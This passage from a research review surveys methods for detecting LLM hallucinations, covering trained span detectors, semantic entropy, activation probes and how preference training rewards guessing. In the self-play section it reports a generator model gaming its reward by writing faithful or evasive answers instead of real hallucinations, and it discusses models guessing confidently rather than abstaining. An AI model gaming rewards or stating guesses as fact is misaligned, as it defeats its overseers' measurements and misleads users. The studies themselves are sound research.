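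Lowering the reward for a correct empty list would not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. If the detector checks an error-free answer four times and scores 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. They would be the same if a correct empty list earned only 0.5. The team instead halved the advantages for all error-free answers, which gave the answers with errors more influence. The table shows averages over the three kinds of text.

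| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 26.2 | 12.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |
| o3 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitating the human labels | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary GRPO | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |

A model with seven billion parameters beat GPT-5, which found more of the hallucinated text but also marked a lot of text that people had not. This is good evidence that a detector learns something from labels that general ability doesn't provide, though part of what it learns is probably the annotators' habits about where a span should begin and end. When the team trained the detector on two of the three kinds of text and tested it on the third, it still did better than the general reasoning models in that comparison, which did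 not include GPT-5 or o3.

Human span labels are scarce, so *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses labels produced by models instead. Its detector, TokenHD, gives every token a score between 0 and 1. It learned mainly from solutions to mathematics problems, where the false statements are wrong steps and results. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem, and four other models marked the errors. These models often misquoted the text they were marking, so one of the four, o4-mini, also matched each quotation to the original wording. The team then combined the four sets of marks into one label per token, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with a small set of reference labels. This produced about 49,000 training examples.

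Most tokens are correct even in a bad solution, so a detector can do well in training by giving everything a low score. The team corrected for this with a weighted loss. For a token with label *a* and predicted score *s*,

loss = −[ (1 − q) · a · log s + q · (1 − a) · log(1 − s) ]

where *q* is the share of tokens labelled as hallucinated. If 5 tokens in 100 are hallucinated, each of them has a weight of 0.95 and each correct token has a weight of 0.05, so the two groups count equally.

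On Math-500, a standard set of problems, the training raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 9.9 to 63.6 on solutions that contained errors. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.5 to 64.6, and it left 98.7% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged. Both models scored higher than three of the four models that had labelled their training data. The fourth, o4-mini, scored 71.4. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels for the test, so these scores measure agreement with those two models. Human raters, with help from another model, rated the reference labels for mathematics and science 4.63 out of 5.

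The detector was much less accurate on text unlike its training data. Its F1 score on programs written by GPT-4o-mini was 49.4 on one benchmark and 41.3 on another. After the team added labelled programs and more mathematics to the training data, these scores rose to 73.6 and 70.2. A change of author was harder to fix, as training on examples from Gemini raised the detector's score on Math-500 solutions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash only from 41.4 to 42.5. This is a problem for preference training, where labels go out of date as the policy changes. Wu and colleagues declined to score ChatGPT's answers with reward models trained on T5-large for a similar reason.

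### A generator of harder mistakes

One way to keep the labels useful is to keep producing new mistakes. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the same small model. One becomes the detector and learns from RAGTruth's human labels. The other, the generator, receives a question with documents and an instruction to write a plausible but wrong answer. The two then train in turns, each staying fixed while the other trains.

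The detector judges each of the generator's answers ten times. If it flags the answer in a fraction *c* of those attempts, the generator receives a reward of 1 − *c*, so a hallucination that the detector catches three times out of ten is worth 0.7. The exception is when *c* is zero. The generator then receives no reward, because the detector could not yet learn from a hallucination it never catches. The detector then trains on the answers that received a reward, mixed with faithful answers, and receives a point for each correct verdict.

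With this reward alone, the generator learned to exploit it by writing faithful answers. The detector usually passed them, correctly, but the system labelled everything from the generator as a hallucination and counted each pass as a miss. If the detector raised one false alarm in ten attempts, the generator received a reward of 0.9. Worse, the faithful answers then entered the detector's training data labelled "hallucinated".

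Yang and colleagues responded with two tests, and rewarded an answer only if it passed at least one. An answer passes the first if it does not contain the known correct answer or another name for it. It passes the second if it mentions a person, place or other named thing that appears in neither the question nor the documents. The generator then learned another way to get rewarded without hallucinating, which was to refuse to answer or write something empty. Asked when a certain chemist died, for example, a model can reply that the chemist was active in the mid-19th century. This passes the first test because it does not contain the correct answer, but it is not a hallucination. The team gave such answers a reward of −1.

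Without the two tests, all 500 trial answers earned a reward, and none of the ten that the team read was a real hallucination. With the tests and the penalty, 91 of the 500 earned a reward, and nine of the ten that the team read were real. With the tests but no penalty, seven in ten were real. These samples are tiny, but the difference between none and nine is too large to be chance. However, the tests miss mistakes in which an answer includes the correct name but confuses the roles of two people in the documents. Such an answer passes neither test, so the generator earns no reward for it.

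One round of self-play raised the F1 score of a Qwen2.5-7B detector on RAGTruth from 78.9 to 80.5, with each answer classified as a whole as hallucinated or not. A version that reasons before giving its verdict improved from 67.4 to 74.3 over three rounds, about level with GPT-4o at 74.5. The best evidence that the changing generator matters is a control experiment with a smaller model on LLM-AggreFact. Its score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round of self-play and 84.4 after two, whereas with a fixed generator and the same amount of training it rose to 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. These are macro-F1 scores on a cleaned version of the benchmark, so they are not comparable with MiniCheck's balanced accuracy. A rival detector trained on a much larger model's explanations scored 86.4.

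Self-play gets more use out of human labels but still needs them. People labelled the data that the detector started from and supplied the correct answers that the first test depends on, although the team describes self-play as working without external supervision.

### Why true examples are not enough

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask what a detector could learn from examples if it had unlimited time and computing power. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector can check whether any statement is true in any world on the list, but it is not told which world is the real one. It receives true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language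 model would produce a given statement.

Let *K* be the set of true statements and *G* the set of statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if *G* contains anything outside *K*. After each example, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, whatever *K* and *G* are, all its guesses are right from some point on.

The first theorem concerns detectors that are given only true statements. Such a detector exists for a list of worlds exactly when some method can identify the real world from true statements alone. One direction is easy to prove, because once a method has settled on the real world, the detector can check the model's possible statements one by one for a false one.

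The other direction uses a working detector to identify the world. For each world on the list, the method treats the set of statements true in that world as if it were a language model's output. It rejects the world if the set lacks a true statement that has already appeared, or if the detector flags the set as containing a falsehood. Eventually, the first world on the list to pass both checks is the real one. Identifying a world in this way is a classic problem in learning theory, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few lists allow it.

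Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a list of worlds in which the "true statements" of world *i* are the multiples of *i*. They state that no detector exists for this list, which is a mistake, although it does not affect the theorem. The smallest multiple of *i* is *i* itself, so a detector that guesses the smallest number seen so far will eventually identify the world.

A different list does defeat every detector. Suppose world *k* contains exactly *k* stars, so the statements from "there is at least 1 star" up to "there are at least *k* stars" are true in it. One further world contains infinitely many stars, so every such statement is true there. The language model makes all of these statements, so it hallucinates in every world except the infinite one.

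If the detector receives only "there is at least 1 star", over and over, it must eventually report that the model hallucinates, since there may be just one star. If "there are at least 2 stars" then appears and only these two statements repeat, the detector must eventually report the same thing again. The examples can continue like this forever. Every statement is then true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector flags it infinitely many times and never settles on the right answer.

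In the second theorem, the detector receives every possible statement, correctly labelled true or false. It only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false so far. In a world with *k* stars, the detector eventually receives "there are at least *k* + 1 stars" with the label "false", and from then on it is right. It never flags a model that doesn't hallucinate. This method works for every list of worlds.

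Karbasi and colleagues point out that their simplifications strengthen the negative result, because a task that is impossible under ideal conditions will not be easier in practice. But the same simplifications weaken the positive result, because the successful detector is a lookup table that never generalizes from one error to another, and generalizing is the whole purpose of training a real detector. The lookup table needs a correct label for every false statement the model could make, and there is no way to tell when it has enough. The paper leaves open how many labels a detector needs and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

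The theorems establish that a detector needs some information about falsehoods, whatever the source. The paper presents them as support for RLHF, but they support training on marked errors better than training on rankings, since a person who prefers one answer has not said that the other is false. The information could also come from outside evidence, because a web page that contradicts a claim can indicate that the claim is false, just as a label would.

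### When labellers miss the error

The most serious practical objection is that people can only mark the errors they notice. Even the specialists in the DeepFact study often misjudged claims in their own fields when they worked alone. Ordinary contractors may do worse, and preference training may make errors harder to spot by making wrong answers more persuasive. A detector trained on such labels learns to classify the missed errors as correct.

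The usual reply is to give the labellers help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF at OpenAI to train models to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code. Some of the labels behind ChatGPT's training were therefore wrong, and a model trained on code could find mistakes in other kinds of work.

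The critic models also report problems that don't exist. A labeller who believes a false critique will mark a correct statement as an error, and may have labelled it correctly without help. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors working with critics caught about as many bugs as the critics did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. Keeping a person involved is therefore useful for labelling, because they remove some of the false alarms and miss few additional errors.

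The trade may not be as good for factual claims. If a critic reports a bug that does not exist, a contractor can often run the code and see that it works. If a critic wrongly says that the Forth Bridge did not open in 1890, a labeller must either trust the critic or look up the date. The DeepFact specialists did much better with help from models, but those models had to back every challenge with evidence. Labelling factual claims is therefore likely to require the same searches as evidence-based checking, though only once per training example rather than for every answer the detector later checks.

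## The case for reading the model's own uncertainty

When a question calls for a fact the model has not learned, the model still has to write something, and what it writes depends partly on chance. The answer may change if someone asks again. The model may also have given the false detail a low probability, and its internal activations may differ from those that accompany a well-learned detail. A detector can use any of these signs without looking anything up.

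Reading the model's own uncertainty helps most where the other two approaches are weakest. Search is slow, and it fails on questions that no web page answers. A small detector that reads only the text struggles when a false statement looks just like a true one. For example, "It opened in 1890" and "It opened in 1892" are equally plausible, so a detector can't tell which is wrong unless it has learned the date. The model that wrote the sentence often carries some trace of whether it had learned the date or was guessing.

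### Asking the model and reading its probabilities

The simplest way to find out how certain a model is about an answer is to ask it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tried this on two of Meta's Llama models. After each answer, they repeated one of its sentences and asked the model whether that sentence contained a hallucination. For short answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89. For sentences from long answers, it was only 0.58 to 0.68, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the models on labelled examples of the task barely helped.

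A model writes its stated confidence the same way it writes any other text. Its token probabilities are closer to the computation, and obtaining them takes no extra computation because the model produces them anyway. The perplexity of a token is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the possible next tokens. On trivia questions, the token entropy of Llama-3.1-8B separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94. On long answers from the same model, the AUROC was only 0.74.

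One weakness of token probabilities is that they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. After "Its frame is", a model might continue with "steel", "made of steel" or "a steel cantilever". It divides its probability among the three, so each looks uncertain, even though the frame is steel in all of them.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning, regardless of wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues designed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) for errors they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one.

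The method first samples ten answers to the question, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It then groups them into clusters by meaning. Two answers belong in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. "Steel" and "The frame is made of steel" meet this condition when they answer the same question. A language model judges entailment, and Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with human raters.

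The last step computes the entropy of the clusters. For a question *x* whose answers fall into clusters C₁, C₂ and so on,

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) log P(Cᵢ | x)

where P(Cᵢ | x) is the total probability of the sampled answers in cluster *i*, scaled so that the clusters add up to 1. If the model's probabilities are not available, a discrete version uses the share of the ten answers in each cluster instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well.

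Suppose a model answers the question "What is the Forth Bridge made of?" ten times. Six answers mean steel, three mean wrought iron and one means cast iron. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant steel, however the model phrased them, and log 10, or 2.30, if they all meant different things. All ten answers to the question share one score, so a detector that flags anything above 0.5 would also flag the six answers that correctly said steel.

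Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with up to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and simple mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every phrasing as a different answer. P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and measures the probability the model gives to the best one being true, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the model's final hidden state scored 0.687. Semantic entropy needed no labelled examples, so it could not lose accuracy because the questions differed from its training data.

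Judging whether two answers mean the same thing can go wrong. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different clusters and reported uncertainty where there was probably none.

Longer answers need extra steps, because a model that rewrites a biography may mention a person's family one time and career the next, and this change of topic doesn't indicate whether any of the facts are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the semantic entropy of these answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. On 150 claims about 21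 people, this worked better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. However, it takes several extra calls to the model for every claim, and it can score claims only after the answer is complete.

### Reading the activations

A probe avoids the repeated sampling. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a hidden state, which is a list of up to several thousand numbers. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

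pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at token *i*, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is the same logistic function as in the reward model. Obeso and colleagues read the hidden state about 95% of the way through the model's layers. The model already computes that state to write the text, so the probe adds almost no computation and can score each token as it appears.

Training a probe still requires labelled mistakes, and the labels have to match individual tokens. Fact-checking pipelines rewrite an answer into separate claims, which breaks the link to the original tokens. Obeso and colleagues instead labelled entities (names, dates, places, quantities and citations), which have clear boundaries in the text. In the answer about the Forth Bridge, the labelled entities might be "1890", "John Fowler", "Benjamin Baker", "wrought iron" and "2015".

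The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 published with SAFE, and LongFact++, a new set about ten times as large. Most of the new prompts were questions on 1,000 narrow topics in fields such as law, medicine and history, with 20 questions per topic. The rest were requests for biographies, research summaries with references, and the background of famous court cases. Citations and case histories contain many details that a model can easily invent.

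The models under study answered these prompts, and Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training data. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. When the team planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeller caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Such errors also affect the labels used to compute the published scores.

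An entity's label often covers more text than the mistake itself. In "born in 2002", only the last two digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore trained the probe on every token at first, then gradually shifted to a loss that uses only the highest score within each entity. If "wrought iron" is a mistake and the probe gives its two words scores of 0.2 and 0.9, the second loss is small because it uses only the 0.9. If the entity is correct, this loss pushes every token's score down, because a single high score would count as a false alarm.

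They also trained a stronger version of the probe with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. These adapters change the model's own computation, and without a constraint they reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, MMLU accuracy was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC on long answers was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe.

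The table shows the AUROC of each signal on Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench contains medical questions, and MATH contains mathematics problems. Neither was in the training data.

| Signal | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
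| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes lead on long answers, but that comparison puts semantic entropy at an unnecessary disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. Those continuations can differ because several true statements could come next, a problem that Farquhar and colleagues wrote their questions to avoid. The comparison on TriviaQA is fairer, since every sample answers the same question. There the linear probe was well ahead on the 70-billion-parameter model, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.92, against 0.91 for semantic entropy and 0.94 for plain token entropy. The TriviaQA scores are also inflated for every method, because the team kept only questions that a model got right or wrong in all five attempts. Probes therefore have their clearest advantage on long answers, where they are highly accurate and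 require very little computation.

Three other models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B) gave similar results on LongFact, with LoRA probes scoring from 0.87 to 0.89 after training on only 2,000 answers each. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reused annotated LongFact and LongFact++ answers to train linear probes and small neural networks on Qwen2.5-7B, and again both beat the uncertainty baselines. Prasad and colleagues, who use probes as rewards, also used LongFact++ prompts, but trained one probe to find the claims and another to classify them.

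A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still make many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, 1,000 entities would produce 72 correct flags and 90 false alarms, for a precision of 44%.

Obeso and colleagues also tested using the flags to withhold answers. Llama-3.3-70B answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and the system replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and right answers from about 212 to 96. That tradeoff might suit looking up drug doses, but most users would not accept losing more than half of the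 right answers.

Entity probes also have trouble when the entities are real but the stated relation between them is false, as when a model writes that Fowler and Baker designed Tower Bridge. The labeller handled some of these cases by marking a whole phrase. The results on MATH, where there are no entities to mark, also suggest that the probes learned to detect more than invented names.

### A mechanism for familiar names

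Research on what makes models answer or decline offers one explanation of what a probe might be detecting. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and makes the model reply that it has too little information to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names become active and suppress this circuit, so the model answers. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognizable concept. When the researchers asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person, the circuit stayed active and the model declined.

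To check that these features cause the behaviour, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The "known answer" features may still suppress the default refusal, and the model invents an answer.

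Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), had already found similar features for athletes, films and other entities. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into separate features. Depending on which feature they strengthened, the model refused questions about entities it recognized or invented details about ones it did not. They had trained the autoencoders on a model before its chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

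A probe that reads the hidden state at a name, or just after it, could pick up how strongly these features are active. That would explain how such a simple classifier can detect invented details, although the link to the probes of Obeso and colleagues is an inference. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

The mechanism also suggests where such a signal would fail. The Forth Bridge is famous, so the familiar-name features would probably be active whether or not the model had learned what the bridge is made of. A probe that relied on them alone would pass the wrong answer "wrought iron". To catch it, the probe would need a signal about the particular fact as well as the name.

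### Detection without correction

If a probe finds the direction in the activations that separates errors from correct answers, pushing the activations along it might correct the errors. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 trivia questions. They took the average difference between the activations behind wrong and right answers, then added a multiple of it to the hidden state just before the model began its answer. They tried three strengths in each direction.

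Steering did not turn a single wrong answer into a right one in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that steering at one layer and one position may be too crude. An exact zero is surprising, since random changes to hundreds of wrong answers would normally make a few of them right by luck. The steering may have hardly changed the answers, or it may have garbled them.

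A third explanation is that the signal indicates that the model is guessing but does not contain the missing fact, so strengthening or weakening it could at most change whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues observed this effect when their steering switched refusals on and off. The two results do not conflict, because Roy and colleagues counted only correct answers as successes, so a steered model that replied "I don't know" would have counted as a failure. Six of the seven models Roy and colleagues tested had also been trained only to predict text, so they were unlikely to decline to answer.

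Obeso and colleagues saw a related effect. Some of their lightly restrained LoRA adapters made the models more cautious, although the training objective covered only detection. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B cited studies on collagen for arthritis, then wrote in its reference list that it could not find them. These are individual examples rather than a measured effect, but they too show models becoming more cautious without gaining knowledge.

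Roy and colleagues also compared their probes with a simple confidence score based on token probabilities. The confidence score did better on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. On Pythia-6.9B its AUROC was 0.76 against the probe's 0.66, and on Qwen2.5-7B, the only one of the seven models trained with RLHF, it was 0.75 against 0.67. These probes had much less training data than those of Obeso and colleagues, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Each was trained on about 400 short answers and used only the first few positions, while Obeso and colleagues had thousands of long answers with many labelled entities in each. A developer with few labelled examples may do better with token probabilities.

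A probe can warn of a hallucination before the model has written anything, which no score based on the output can do. A system could use that warning to run a search and let the model answer from the results. In Roy and colleagues' tests, this early signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B. For both models it was stronger than the signal four tokens into the answer, with p-values of 0.038 and 0.012. The paper states that the second result survives a Holm-Bonferroni correction for testing seven models, but that correction requires a p-value below 0.0071, and neither result meets that threshold.

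### Falsehoods that the model repeats

All of this assumes that the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Suppose a model's training data often described the Forth Bridge as wrought iron, and the model gives that answer ten times out of ten. Its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had correctly answered "steel" ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such errors. In the University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the work, Farquhar described confident and systematic failures as the most dangerous kind.

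In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all meant the same as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, and sometimes slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeated sampling cannot reveal. Preference training may increase that share if it makes a model's answers more uniform.

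The size of this share depends on how researchers measure certainty. *HACK* (2025) found that, on questions for which the model had the right answer, 9% to 43% of hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) put the figure at about 20% for a Mistral model in one setting, based on the model's probabilities, and gave examples that also had low semantic entropy. Both papers' figures exclude errors on facts the model never learned, so neither is a share of all hallucinations. Farquhar and colleagues argued that arbitrary errors were the main kind in 2024, because a method designed only for those errors had outperformed more general detectors.

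Tan and colleagues then tested how well each signal separates the two kinds of error from correct answers. The table shows the range of AUROC scores across four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
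| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the samples for such an error all agree. Its detection scores can even fall below 0.5, because some correct answers vary a little between samples. Those answers get a higher entropy than a falsehood that never varies, so the detector ranks them as more suspicious.

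Probes lose accuracy but stay well above guessing, so they must be detecting something other than the spread of possible answers. An experiment by Obeso and colleagues supports this. They ran one model's text through a second model and applied the second model's probe. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe was applied to its own model's text. The second model had not generated the text, so its probe could not have been detecting the first model's uncertainty. The probe's output probably reflects, at least in part, whether a statement fits what the second model has learned.

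Tan and colleagues used this to catch more of the consistent errors. Different models tend to repeat different falsehoods. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. The team therefore passed each answer through a second model, trained a probe there as well, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) · (own probe) + λ · (second model's probe)

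The weight λ on the second model's probe was chosen using separate validation questions. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.88, with a λ of 0.85. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the first model's own probe contributed nothing. The gain therefore came largely from using a stronger model, much as a grader does, although a probe needs only one pass over the text. Both probes could still miss a misconception common enough to appear in both models' training data.

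### Access and new subjects

Anyone who can put the same question to a model ten times can compute discrete semantic entropy. Token probabilities are available only if the provider shares them, and OpenAI did not share them for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments. Probes use the model's activations, which only the developer can read if the model is closed. A user can instead pass the text through a second, open model that has its own probe. But in Obeso and colleagues' tests, every probe did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model has not learned some of the facts that a large one gets right. A probe on a small open model may therefore wrongly flag many correct answers from a leading closed model.

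Developers can read their own model's hidden states, but a detector trained on them may become less accurate when the subject changes. Farquhar and colleagues found that such a classifier was less accurate when trained on one set of questions and tested on another, whereas semantic entropy requires no training. Tan and colleagues trained probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, and vice versa. The probes still detected varying errors well, with AUROC scores of 0.86 to 0.92, but scored only 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors, for which probes are most useful.

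The linear probes of Obeso and colleagues did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, which suggests that broad training data solves part of the problem. However, LongFact++ included medicine, so HealthBench tested new prompts more than a new subject. Probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of specialized probes on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers were about 0.10 behind on long ones, regardless of the number of training examples. Short answers are much cheaper to label, but this gap rules out training only on them as an easy way to save money. Preference training changes the model's activations as well as its answers, so probes can go out of date like other trained detectors.

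## Does training on human preferences weaken the warning signs?

A detector that relies on a model's own uncertainty works only if the model behaves differently when it is guessing. Preference training could remove this difference by making guesses look like learned answers. The incentives in preference training give reason to expect this, and experiments confirm it for some signals. But feedback training has also made some models more truthful, and developers can partly restore the weakened signals.

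### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. Suppose a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A student who is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average by giving it and zero by writing "I don't know". Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the team examined mark answers this way.

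Human preferences can encourage guessing, as exam marks can. If raters usually prefer a specific answer to "I don't know" and cannot tell that the answer is wrong, the reward model learns to score guesses above abstentions.

The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, a correct one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects this score from answering:

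p − L(1 − p)

The score is zero when *L* equals p/(1 − p). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the marker therefore sets the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t)

At a confidence threshold *t* of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. If a model is 30% confident, a guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above a confidence of two thirds. The later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses 3.

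Both papers recommend stating the rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. The 2026 paper tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

When a model ignores an instruction to abstain, its guessing can still be detected. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A detector that compares repeated answers would have caught this.

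### Recognizing errors and making them

The incentive argument explains why false statements persist after feedback training, but not where they come from. Kalai and colleagues trace them to a classification problem. They imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are random errors. The task is to label each statement as valid or not. Any language model can do this if it labels a statement valid whenever its probability exceeds a fixed threshold, which they set at 1/|E|. They then prove that

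err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_class is the share of test statements it mislabels. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training data.

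A question about one person's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If the model mislabels 10% of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, at least 19% of what it writes about them will be wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining.

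The inequality implies that a calibrated model that makes few errors must be good at recognizing them. It does not rule out that a model that makes many errors is also good at recognizing them, and a detector that uses the model's own probabilities depends on this being true.

Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text. Preference training has a different objective, so δ can grow. A larger δ is not always bad, because a model that abstains on every birthday it has not learned is miscalibrated by this definition but makes no errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

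### Calibration before and after feedback training

The best-known measurement is in the 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which compared the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions before and after its feedback training. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The comparison covered only one model and questions answered with a single letter.

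Free-form answers need another definition of confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models, which had only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

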